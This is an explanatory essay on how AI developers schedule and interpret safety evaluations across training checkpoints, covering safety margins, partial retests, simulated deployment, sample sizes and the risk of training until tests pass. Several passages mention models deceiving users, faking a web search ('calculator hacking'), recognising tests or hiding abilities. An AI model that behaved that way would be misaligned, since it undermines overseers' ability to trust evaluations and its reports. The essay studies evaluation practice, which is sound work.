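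Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on computing power, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, according to the extracts on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this acceleration met METR frequently and helped with data and analysis. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

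METR based its main estimate on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). More broadly, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

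At 1.9 times the old pace, as much progress happens during an eight-week review as used to happen in about 15 weeks, with a confidence interval of 12 to 22 weeks. Multiplying the growth factors in the table by 1.9 would be a mistake because the index and the time horizon use different scales, and the recent time-horizon estimates already include some models from the faster period.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had several reservations about its estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about this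 figure.

Anthropic kept producing models during METR's study. METR identified three recent internal models by codename, and The Indian Express reports that their training ended in July for Model 2, August to September for Model 3, and September to October for Model 4. Model 4 almost certainly finished training during the study, and Model 3 probably did. METR also published a separate evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about halfway through the study.

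新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) that Model 4 scored 178.6 on Anthropic's index, against 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, on thezvi, treats 1.5 points as about a month of progress. By that conversion, Model 4 was nearly three months ahead of Opus 5.5 and about four months ahead of Mythos 5.1.

A general index can miss improvements that matter inside the company. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5, but Mowshowitz suspects this understates the difference, because Anthropic may not have trained Model 2 in a wide range of general skills. Anthropic meant to use Model 2 only internally, so reviewers would never have reviewed it if they had started work only when Anthropic prepared a public release.

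In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure that staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and making individual employees faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

If METR had spent those 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's best model as of 12 August, a better one would almost certainly have existed by the time it finished. But METR was studying the company's rate of progress, so each new model gave it more data. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of about 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR reached 1.9 by including newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at the public models could still have believed that there had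 been a single jump with Mythos and no lasting acceleration. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within METR's margin of error, so it doesn't mean that progress sped up between the two estimates.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding had changed several times as Anthropic provided more detailed information. There was also some disagreement within METR's team, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

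Outsiders can check only part of the work. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

On 5 November, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

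In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not reach its threshold for automated research, which it described as compressing two years of progress into one. It was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. If the July models had crossed the early warning threshold, they did so at least four weeks before METR's study began, and Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4 by the time METR could say so publicly.

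## Testing early and leaving a safety margin

METR's November review would have been more useful for judging Models 3 and 4 if the July models had been far below Anthropic's early warning threshold. A model that is several doublings away from a dangerous ability will probably still lack it after another two months of training. The July models may have left no margin for later growth.

A company that tests early evaluates a checkpoint while training continues and calculates the safety margin, which is the gap between the measured capability and the threshold. If further training raises capability by less than this margin, the company can release a later checkpoint without repeating the full review. This gives testers time to work carefully without making developers stop training.

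### What the argument assumes

Suppose checkpoint A scores well below a threshold. The company needs three assumptions to conclude that checkpoint C is below it too.

To set a safety margin, a company has to put an upper bound on how much the model's ability could grow between the tested checkpoint and the next test result. This period is longer than the interval between tests because the next test also takes time. If a company starts a test every three months (91 days) and each one takes six weeks, it relies on each result until 133 days after it saved the tested checkpoint. An ability that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of 2.1 in 133 days, compared with 1.7 in 91 days.

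The company also has to assume that the test brought out the model's full capability. If the threshold is 40 hours and testers measure 20 hours for a model that could manage 35 with better prompts, the margin is 5 hours rather than the apparent 20. People may also discover better prompts after the test, which can shrink the margin without any further training.

Finally, the threshold has to mark the point where the danger begins. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 safety policy, calls the "High" threshold for cybersecurity vague. The threshold requires a model to automate cyber work, but a model might help human hackers enormously before it can automate anything, so it could be dangerous while still far below the threshold. A wider margin can make up for faster growth or weak elicitation, but not for a threshold based on the wrong capability.

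### Calculating the margin

If an ability grows exponentially, a later checkpoint is covered as long as:

measured value × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time) × error factor < threshold

The delay runs from the tested checkpoint to the next test result. The error factor allows for the test having understated the model's ability. For example, a factor of 1.3 means the true value could be 30% higher than the measured value.

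Suppose a company measures a time horizon of 20 hours and has set its threshold at 40 hours. Its next result will arrive in 56 days, and it uses an error factor of 1.3. These values are invented, but the two doubling times in the table, about four months and 89 days, are published estimates.

| | Doubling every 122 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Expected horizon after 56 days | 27.5 hours | 30.9 hours |
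| With the error factor | 35.7 hours | 40.2 hours |
| Below the 40-hour threshold? | Yes | No |
| Longest delay that would pass | 75 days | 55 days |
| Highest measurement that would pass | 22.3 hours | 19.8 hours |

The company can calculate the longest allowable delay by multiplying the doubling time by log₂(threshold ÷ (measured value × error factor)). With the faster growth rate, the test result expires one day too soon. Nobody knows these quantities precisely enough for one day to matter, but both growth rates are reasonable, and the company's decision depends on which one it picks.

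The error factor can matter much more than the growth rate. The top of METR's 5-to-66-hour confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 3.6 times its geometric midpoint. With an error factor of 3.6 and the slower growth rate, the model in the example could reach 99 hours. To pass, its measured result would have to be about 8 hours or less. Most of the margin would then cover uncertainty about the model the company had already tested.

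Real thresholds are also harder to use than a number of hours. The company has to decide which test score corresponds to, say, giving a novice significant help with a biological weapon. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Without such a score, a company can use the formula to calculate how fast a margin shrinks, but not how large it was at the start.

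### Intervals based on time and compute

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy set a three-month interval between evaluations and included a "scaling buffer", meaning that the tests should give enough warning to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, using the extra time to improve elicitation. In one area of risk, it hadn't designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques couldn't confidently predict the buffer, so it relied on observations and rough estimates. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or make several attempts and keep the best. Anthropic judged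 that these shortcomings posed minimal risk.

Three extra days matter little, because ability that doubles every four months grows by less than 2% in that time. Anthropic's solution mattered more. It extended the interval to six months so that teams wouldn't have to rush their elicitation. At the same growth rate, the safety margin must cover 2.8-fold growth over six months, compared with 1.7-fold over three. The change may have improved the company's measurements, but it also required a wider margin when the company couldn't reliably predict how wide that margin should be.

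OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tied tests to training instead of the calendar. The company would run evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. According to the rule METR quotes, this included whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

Under the early 2025 version of its framework, as quoted by METR, Google DeepMind planned to run "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold low enough to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The bottom row of the table shows such a threshold for the invented example. The framework had no fixed number, and DeepMind could test more often or lower the threshold if progress sped up.

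Naver, a South Korean technology company, aimed to test its models every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. Microsoft planned a preliminary check of its models at least every six months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

### Why effective compute is a poor clock

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods. If a new method achieves the same performance with a third of the calculation, it triples the effective compute of the same hardware. In Anthropic's example, three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup".

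This measure is convenient when most progress comes from larger pretraining runs. A company plans its compute in advance, so before training starts it can schedule a test at each doubling of compute.

Measuring compute works badly when progress comes from post-training. Suppose a company spends 95 units of compute on pretraining and 5 on reinforcement learning. If it doubles the reinforcement learning, total compute rises by only 5%, far too little to trigger a test under OpenAI's 2023 rule. The model might still have become much better at hacking. Better prompts and tools can also add ability without any training compute.

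OpenAI acknowledged in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and that it needed evaluations it could run more frequently.

A company could include these gains by asking how much compute an older method would have needed to match the new model's scores. But it would have to run a first test to find out whether a full one was due, which can work if the first test takes little work. Under the second version of its policy, Anthropic ran a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed comprehensively. One criterion was an improvement on automated tests equivalent to four times the effective compute. The other was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation improvements. Anthropic used calendar time for the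 second because it had no better way to measure the effect of these improvements.

### From fixed intervals to judgement

More recent policies rely less on numbers. METR's December 2025 comparison quotes the second version of OpenAI's framework. It applies to any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold if the company's existing safeguards report doesn't address the risks of that threshold. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI selects "an appropriate checkpoint" to assess. Someone therefore has to forecast the risk well, or notice the unexpected gain, before the framework leads to a test.

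In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach. On 18 August, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Under version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It repeats the assessment for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. To check for these changes, it can run automated benchmarks on several candidates after a training run.

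Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, the company publishes a separate analysis between its scheduled risk reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days from that judgement to publish an analysis.

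These rules can respond to progress that a compute count would miss, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has followed them. Anthropic could report being three days late because its first policy set a deadline. It is much harder to show that a company was late in deciding that a model was "significantly more capable".

After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, reviewed the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company wouldn't keep in practice, but worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The same trade-off applies to testing intervals. An interval that forces testers to rush may produce poor evidence, but removing it makes delay easier to hide.

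### Testing the actual model instead

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, describes two ways to avoid deploying a dangerous model. A company can test the model itself before deployment, or it can test a similar, older model and require a result so far below the danger level that the new one is very unlikely to be dangerous.

On this view, a company may not need to test the final model. When news reports revealed that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o, Stein-Perlman argued that having little time to test the final version need not be a serious problem, since a careful test of a recent version would be enough if the margin were large. He objected that OpenAI's safety plan seemed to depend on testing the final model well, and that the company had neither done that nor established a margin. He made a similar complaint about o1, because OpenAI had run tests on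 a weaker checkpoint. He later acknowledged that OpenAI's policy was ambiguous about whether it had to test every final model.

He also criticised the other companies. Google DeepMind had chosen the margin approach but, as far as he knew, hadn't yet defined its thresholds or buffers. Anthropic's first policy had used a margin, but he thought the October 2024 replacement offered only a very weak one. Anthropic's difficulty in predicting its buffer supports that criticism. The companies have since revised the policies he was judging.

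Stein-Perlman also objected that OpenAI hadn't published its GPT-4o evaluations or the scorecard it had promised. OpenAI had said only that the model didn't score above "Medium" in any category. That doesn't show how far the model was below "High", which is what someone relying on a safety margin most needs to know. A model just below "High" and one far below it could both be rated "Medium", but only the second could safely become much more capable before another test.

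Testing the final model makes the safety argument simpler, because the company doesn't have to predict how much capabilities will grow or explain why two checkpoints are similar. But a careful test of an almost-finished model may provide better evidence than a rushed test of the finished one, depending on what training remains. Two models with the same post-training may differ little if one has had 90% of the other's pretraining. If the earlier checkpoint has also missed the last 30% of post-training, the difference could be significant.

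### Sudden jumps

The formula assumes steady growth, but a dangerous ability could appear quickly even if the skills behind it improve gradually. Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete the attack in about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰). If its success rate per step rises to 95%, it will complete about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Testers who measured only completed attacks would see a sudden jump.

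They can reduce this problem by testing the steps separately and basing the threshold on those results. This gives an earlier warning, as long as they have identified the right steps. It wouldn't help with an attack that uses an entirely different method.

In its 2024 self-review, Anthropic considered its rough predictions acceptable because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. By August 2026 the company was less confident about smooth progress. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

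A model that speeds up AI research can shorten the doubling time used to calculate its own safety margin. If the time-horizon doubling time fell from 122 to 61 days, the invented model would reach a time horizon of 49 hours after 56 days, including the error factor. At the original rate, it would have reached 36 hours and passed.

A company can handle faster progress by testing more often, as DeepMind proposed, or by assuming a pessimistic growth rate from the start. Testing more often helps only if the company notices the acceleration before the margin runs out. Assuming a pessimistic rate avoids that problem, but it will sometimes lead the company to delay a model that would have been safe.

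### Propensities have no growth curve

A company can estimate how long a model's time horizon takes to double, but it has no comparable basis for predicting how often the next checkpoint will deceive its users, because further training can make deception more or less frequent.

A numerical limit doesn't solve this. Under xAI's risk policy, as METR quotes it, a model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements with what it appears to know. A checkpoint with a dishonesty rate of 20% would pass. But unless the company has reason to expect the rate to change slowly, it can't tell much from the 30-point gap about how long the result will remain valid.

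One reply is that propensity doesn't matter much while the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. A model that can't carry out sabotage will fail even if it tries, so a capability margin can cover changes in both capability and propensity. This argument works well for weak models but becomes less useful as they approach the threshold.

A consistent record across several earlier models is also some evidence about the next one, especially if the company trained them all in similar ways. That record can help the company judge how likely a problem is, but it doesn't provide a growth rate. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that its experience with previous models makes severe, widespread and undetected misalignment unlikely in the ones the report covers. It combines this evidence with an alignment assessment of the newer models.

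### When the margin runs out

A safety margin is most useful when models are far from dangerous. As models approach a threshold, a small measurement error can change the conclusion, and the company has less time before it needs another test result. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

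OpenAI had used up its safety margin in cybersecurity by September. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold. After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a suitably equipped Astra can discover new security flaws and work out attacks on many well-defended targets without human direction.

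Early testing can still help at this stage by giving the company time to prepare. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI would act if it forecast that a model would reach a threshold. The European code of practice similarly requires companies to act if they can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable. A company can therefore have reason to start work on safeguards even when the margin is too small to justify a release.

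Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company can no longer argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability. It has to show that its safeguards work, and a small update to a classifier can change whether they do, even if the model hasn't become more capable. If there is a higher threshold, the company can still use a margin to argue that the model is below it. The European code requires companies to define at least one risk tier that the model hasn't reached. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, "Critical" is the higher of the two capability thresholds, so OpenAI would need to define a higher one before it could measure a new margin for Astra's cyber abilities.

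## Retesting new checkpoints and what a pass then shows

A company that has used up its safety margin, or never measured one, needs another reason to believe that the results of testing checkpoint A still apply to checkpoint C. Even if little training separates the two, the company has to know whether the results depend on anything that training changed.

Suppose the extra training teaches a model to follow formatting instructions more exactly. Its score on multiple-choice biology questions may hardly change, but in a hacking test that requires precisely formatted commands, it could succeed at many tasks it previously failed.

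### The dispute over o1

OpenAI faced this problem in December 2024 with o1, one of its first reasoning models. It had run some of the tests in o1's system card, including those for dangerous capabilities, on a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI judged that the results also applied to the released model because the later changes were incremental.

Many readers didn't realise at first that OpenAI had tested a different checkpoint from the one it released. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, pointed out that o1 scored worse than the earlier o1-preview on several of OpenAI's own benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the released o1 was better than the tested checkpoint, which did not follow instructions as well. He said he wasn't sure why the company hadn't communicated this better.

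In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had published safety results under the name of a model it had not fully tested. He couldn't tell which results, if any, applied to o1 pro, a second version released at the same time. He sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results described the released models, but two days later he had not received a substantive answer.

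Roon argued in defence that rapid progress forced OpenAI to write these documents more often, and that the dangerous-capability tests were meant to certify that a model was safe, not to show off its best score. A LessWrong essay, *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem*, interpreted this as an admission that the tests were a nuisance and that a rough approximation would do. It recommended making tests so easy to run that even a sceptical researcher has no reason to skip them.

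Roon had a point. A company that only wants to show that a model is below a threshold doesn't need an exact score, and Mowshowitz himself would have been surprised if o1 had deserved a "High" rating in any category. But the one difference roon described was that the tested checkpoint was worse at following instructions. That would tend to lower its scores, so the results could understate what the released model can do.

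METR's evaluation of o1 suggests how large this effect can be. METR estimated that about 70% of the model's failures were probably spurious, for example because it misused its tools. Suppose a model completes 40% of its tasks and 70% of its failures are spurious. If later training fixes half of those spurious failures, the success rate rises to 61%, even though the model has learned nothing new about the tasks. OpenAI could call such training incremental and be wrong about how much it changes the score.

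OpenAI handled its next reasoning model more carefully. The *o3-mini system card*, published in January 2025, named two checkpoints and listed the results that came from the earlier one: the red-teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants. OpenAI carried over the results of these slow tests, which needed people, and ran everything else on the launched version. It judged that the earlier results remained valid because the base model was the same and the post-training improvements were small.

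The practice was still controversial in April 2025, when the Financial Times raised it in a report on shortened testing at OpenAI. In that report, as quoted by Outsource Accelerator, a former technical employee said it was bad practice to "release a model which is different from the one you evaluated." OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder. Outsiders could check that claim only if OpenAI published scores for both on at least some of the same tests.

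By late 2025, the largest developers were more often testing the model versions they released. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared their safety reports and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had run their final biological and chemical safety tests on the released versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

System cards in 2026 give more detail about versions. For example, Anthropic includes notes on snapshots, and OpenAI includes notes on the GPT-5.5 checkpoints that SecureBio tested. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI also warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. A reader comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be seeing scores from a version of Sol that didn't exist when OpenAI published Sol's system card.

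### Partial retests

In a partial retest, the company reruns a set of quick tests on the new checkpoint and repeats the slow tests only if the quick results have shifted. In the invented timeline, the testers could spend a few days running automated biology and hacking tests on both A and C, with the same prompts, tools and computing allowance. If the scores match, they carry over the results of the uplift trial from A. If only the biology score jumps, they repeat the biology trial but not the hacking work.

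The company has to decide beforehand how large a shift in scores should trigger more testing, because scores also move for trivial reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed some of Astra's scores after publishing its launch post. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the run and the scaffold, which is the software around the model. A one-point threshold would therefore trigger constant retesting, while a ten-point threshold could miss a real change.

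Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If a company compares two equally capable checkpoints on 40 independent tests, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, there is an 87% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Before the company commits to another uplift trial, it can use fresh prompts to rerun the test that raised the alarm. But if staff get used to dismissing alarms as noise, they may dismiss a real one.

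### Predicting the tests that nobody reruns

A partial retest works only if scores on the quick tests change when scores on the slow ones would. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), Microsoft researchers Zeng and Papailiopoulos studied how closely benchmark scores move together. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. These results included only 23.3% of the possible scores, and the researchers built a method called BenchPress to predict the rest.

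BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to log(s ÷ (100 − s)). This spreads out scores near 0 and 100, where a difference of one or two points can mean a lot. It then puts all the benchmarks on a common scale and fits this formula to the known scores:

predicted score = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets account for strong models and easy benchmarks. The two u values describe the model, the two v values describe the benchmark, and their products capture how well the model and benchmark suit each other. BenchPress then converts the result back to a percentage.

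Such a short formula works because two factors explain more than 90% of the variation in scores among the models tested on the same benchmarks. The first is general ability. The second separates subjects, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web research towards the other.

When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. Five benchmarks were enough to predict the rest of a model's scores to within 3.93 points, or 4.55 points if all five had to be cheap to run. These two figures somewhat understate the error, because the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same data they were trying to predict and counted the five known scores as perfect predictions.

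They also ran a stricter test on 27 models, predicting each one only from models released before it. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Known scores again counted as zero error, which matters most when there are ten of them. For a model with 30 published scores, the reported median would then be roughly the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 scores that had to be predicted.

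These errors are probably too large for comparing checkpoints. BenchPress put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart, but only 83.8% of the time across all pairs. Two checkpoints from the same training run may differ by only two or three points.

The study compared different finished models, mostly on capability benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on checkpoints. It could work better, because the data would include a full set of scores for checkpoint A, which is closely related to C. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions improve when the data includes similar models.

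But the method depends on skills improving together. If a developer trains C on extra virology, its coding and mathematics scores may stay the same, and BenchPress would then predict that its virology score had too. A safety team most needs to catch this sort of narrow improvement.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 as a predictor, giving it scores from five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points with the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 without them. Much of its advantage may have come from memorized published information about the models, which wouldn't help with an unreleased checkpoint.

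Predictions are more useful for deciding which slow tests to repeat first. The researchers built a second tool that estimates how reliable each prediction is, and the 20% it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.83 points. A company could start with the tests whose predictions are least reliable or whose predicted scores are close to a threshold.

### Simulating a model's deployment

BenchPress is mainly about what models can do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave once people were using it.

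The researchers, all at OpenAI, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or deceiving the user about a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. After the release, they repeated the measurement on real traffic to check the forecast.

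The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the actual rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they have caused trouble before, covered 13 of these changes. Those tests got the direction right for 7 of the 13, while the simulation got it right for 12.

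Improving on the assumption that nothing had changed was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better on average. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 more stable ones.

The old rate was often a reasonable forecast even between separate releases, which gives some support to carrying results over. But the exceptions can be large. The measured rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI's usual tests recorded no failures for either model. The simulation predicted a rise, but only from 0.7 to 1.3.

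The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. They estimate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

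The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly before its release, then revised them after improving the method but before looking at the results. They later corrected two errors in their analysis, although each correction made their method look worse. Because the corrections came after they had seen the results, they don't treat the method's advantage over the usual tests as confirmed.

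Simulation also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When the researchers asked a model to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests and 5.38% of the real conversations as tests. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

A company can rerun the simulation on each new checkpoint with the same conversations, so it is a good candidate for a partial retest of behaviour. It is less suitable for tasks where the model takes actions. Letting an unreleased model edit real files could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict, so the researchers used another model to imitate the tools. With access to a copy of the code, past tool results and other information, the imitation fooled a judging model 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without this information, it fooled the judge 11.6% of the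 time.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside evaluators usually have no access to private conversations, so the researchers tested a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but weak evidence for a release decision.

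Old conversations can't cover uses that only a new model makes possible. The main study also left out business customers, conversations with file attachments, and software that connects to the model directly. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### How many prompts a retest needs

Suppose checkpoint A misbehaves in 1% of replies, and a company wants to know whether the rate has doubled in checkpoint C. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the power). The number of prompts each checkpoint needs is then approximately:

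n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, n is about 2,300. A company that used 200 prompts for each checkpoint would expect two failures from A and four from C, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Sometimes a company wants to show that a failure is rare in one checkpoint rather than compare two. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

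| Failure rate | Prompts per checkpoint to detect a doubling | Clean trials to rule out that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 30 |
| 1% | 2,300 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 23,500 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 235,000 | 30,000 |

Each row needs about ten times as many prompts as the one above. For short chat replies, even the bottom row may be practical. But if each trial is a coding task that takes an hour, 30,000 trials would take more than 12 days with 100 running at once, and there might be another checkpoint by then.

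Giving both checkpoints the same prompts can reduce the number needed. In the best case, C fails on every prompt that A failed on, and on an equal number of others. Then only the new failures matter, and about 800 prompts would be enough to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. Real models give varied answers to the same prompt, so the reduction will usually be smaller.

The calculations also assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A company that tests a model on 30,000 versions of the same request may learn a lot about that request but very little about anything else.

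The grader also has to detect the failures. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. If their audit could reliably detect a new behaviour from a single example, finding no examples would have ruled out any new behaviour more common than about 1 in 233,000. They assumed instead that the audit would need ten examples to detect a behaviour reliably, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This raised the lowest rate they could rule out to about 1 in 35,000.

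### Training until the tests pass

Testing every checkpoint helps developers spot a fault soon after it appears. Anthropic tested many snapshots of its Claude 4 models this way in 2025. A critic objected that if a company uses the results to guide training and continues until most of the tests pass, the released model was always going to pass. Passing would no longer be good evidence that the model is safe.

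The model might have learned to behave well only in situations like those in the tests, or it might have learned to recognise tests. Or the company might have picked, by luck, the one checkpoint that passed while similar ones failed.

A company that tests many bad checkpoints can get a pass by luck alone. If each has a 10% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

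Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's training method is faulty and produces only bad checkpoints, each with a 10% chance of passing. A sound method produces good checkpoints, each with a 90% chance of passing. If the company tests one checkpoint and it passes, the chance that the method is faulty falls from 20% to about 3%. If all we know is that at least one of ten checkpoints passed, the chance falls only to 14%.

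Successive checkpoints share most of their training, so their results won't be independent. If they all have the same fault and the test always misses it, testing ten times is no more misleading than testing once. But training can also make a bad checkpoint more likely to pass by teaching it what the test rewards. In that case, 65% would be too low.

If nine checkpoints fail and the tenth passes, someone who sees all ten results has good reason to worry, but they wouldn't know that if the company disclosed only the last one. The company may well have fixed the fault after the ninth failure, but the pass alone isn't enough to tell a repair from a lucky result.

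Anthropic staff who worked on the Claude 4 assessment disputed the critic's description. They said they hadn't trained hard against a fixed set of alignment tests, and when they had used one test heavily during training, they gave more weight to others. They also thought that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some earlier point in its training, so the record from earlier snapshots was itself evidence. One of them acknowledged that continually inventing new attacks doesn't eliminate the problem, because a company could still train until its testers run out of ideas.

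The objection applies mainly to tests of behaviour and safeguards. Developers don't usually train a model to get worse at biology until it passes a dangerous-capability test, although a model could learn to hide its ability.

### Keeping the tests informative

A held-out test, which uses material kept out of training, can show whether a model has learned to behave well in general or only on the examples it trained on. OpenAI used this approach to test Astra's resistance to jailbreaks. Half the prompts in each fixed set came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to create training data. OpenAI also used held-out attackers that could adapt over several turns of conversation, and Astra did better against them than earlier models had.

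A developer can go further and write the test after training ends, so that it could not have influenced the model. In one of its September revisions to the Astra card, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built this way. It added that seeing no failures in these tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

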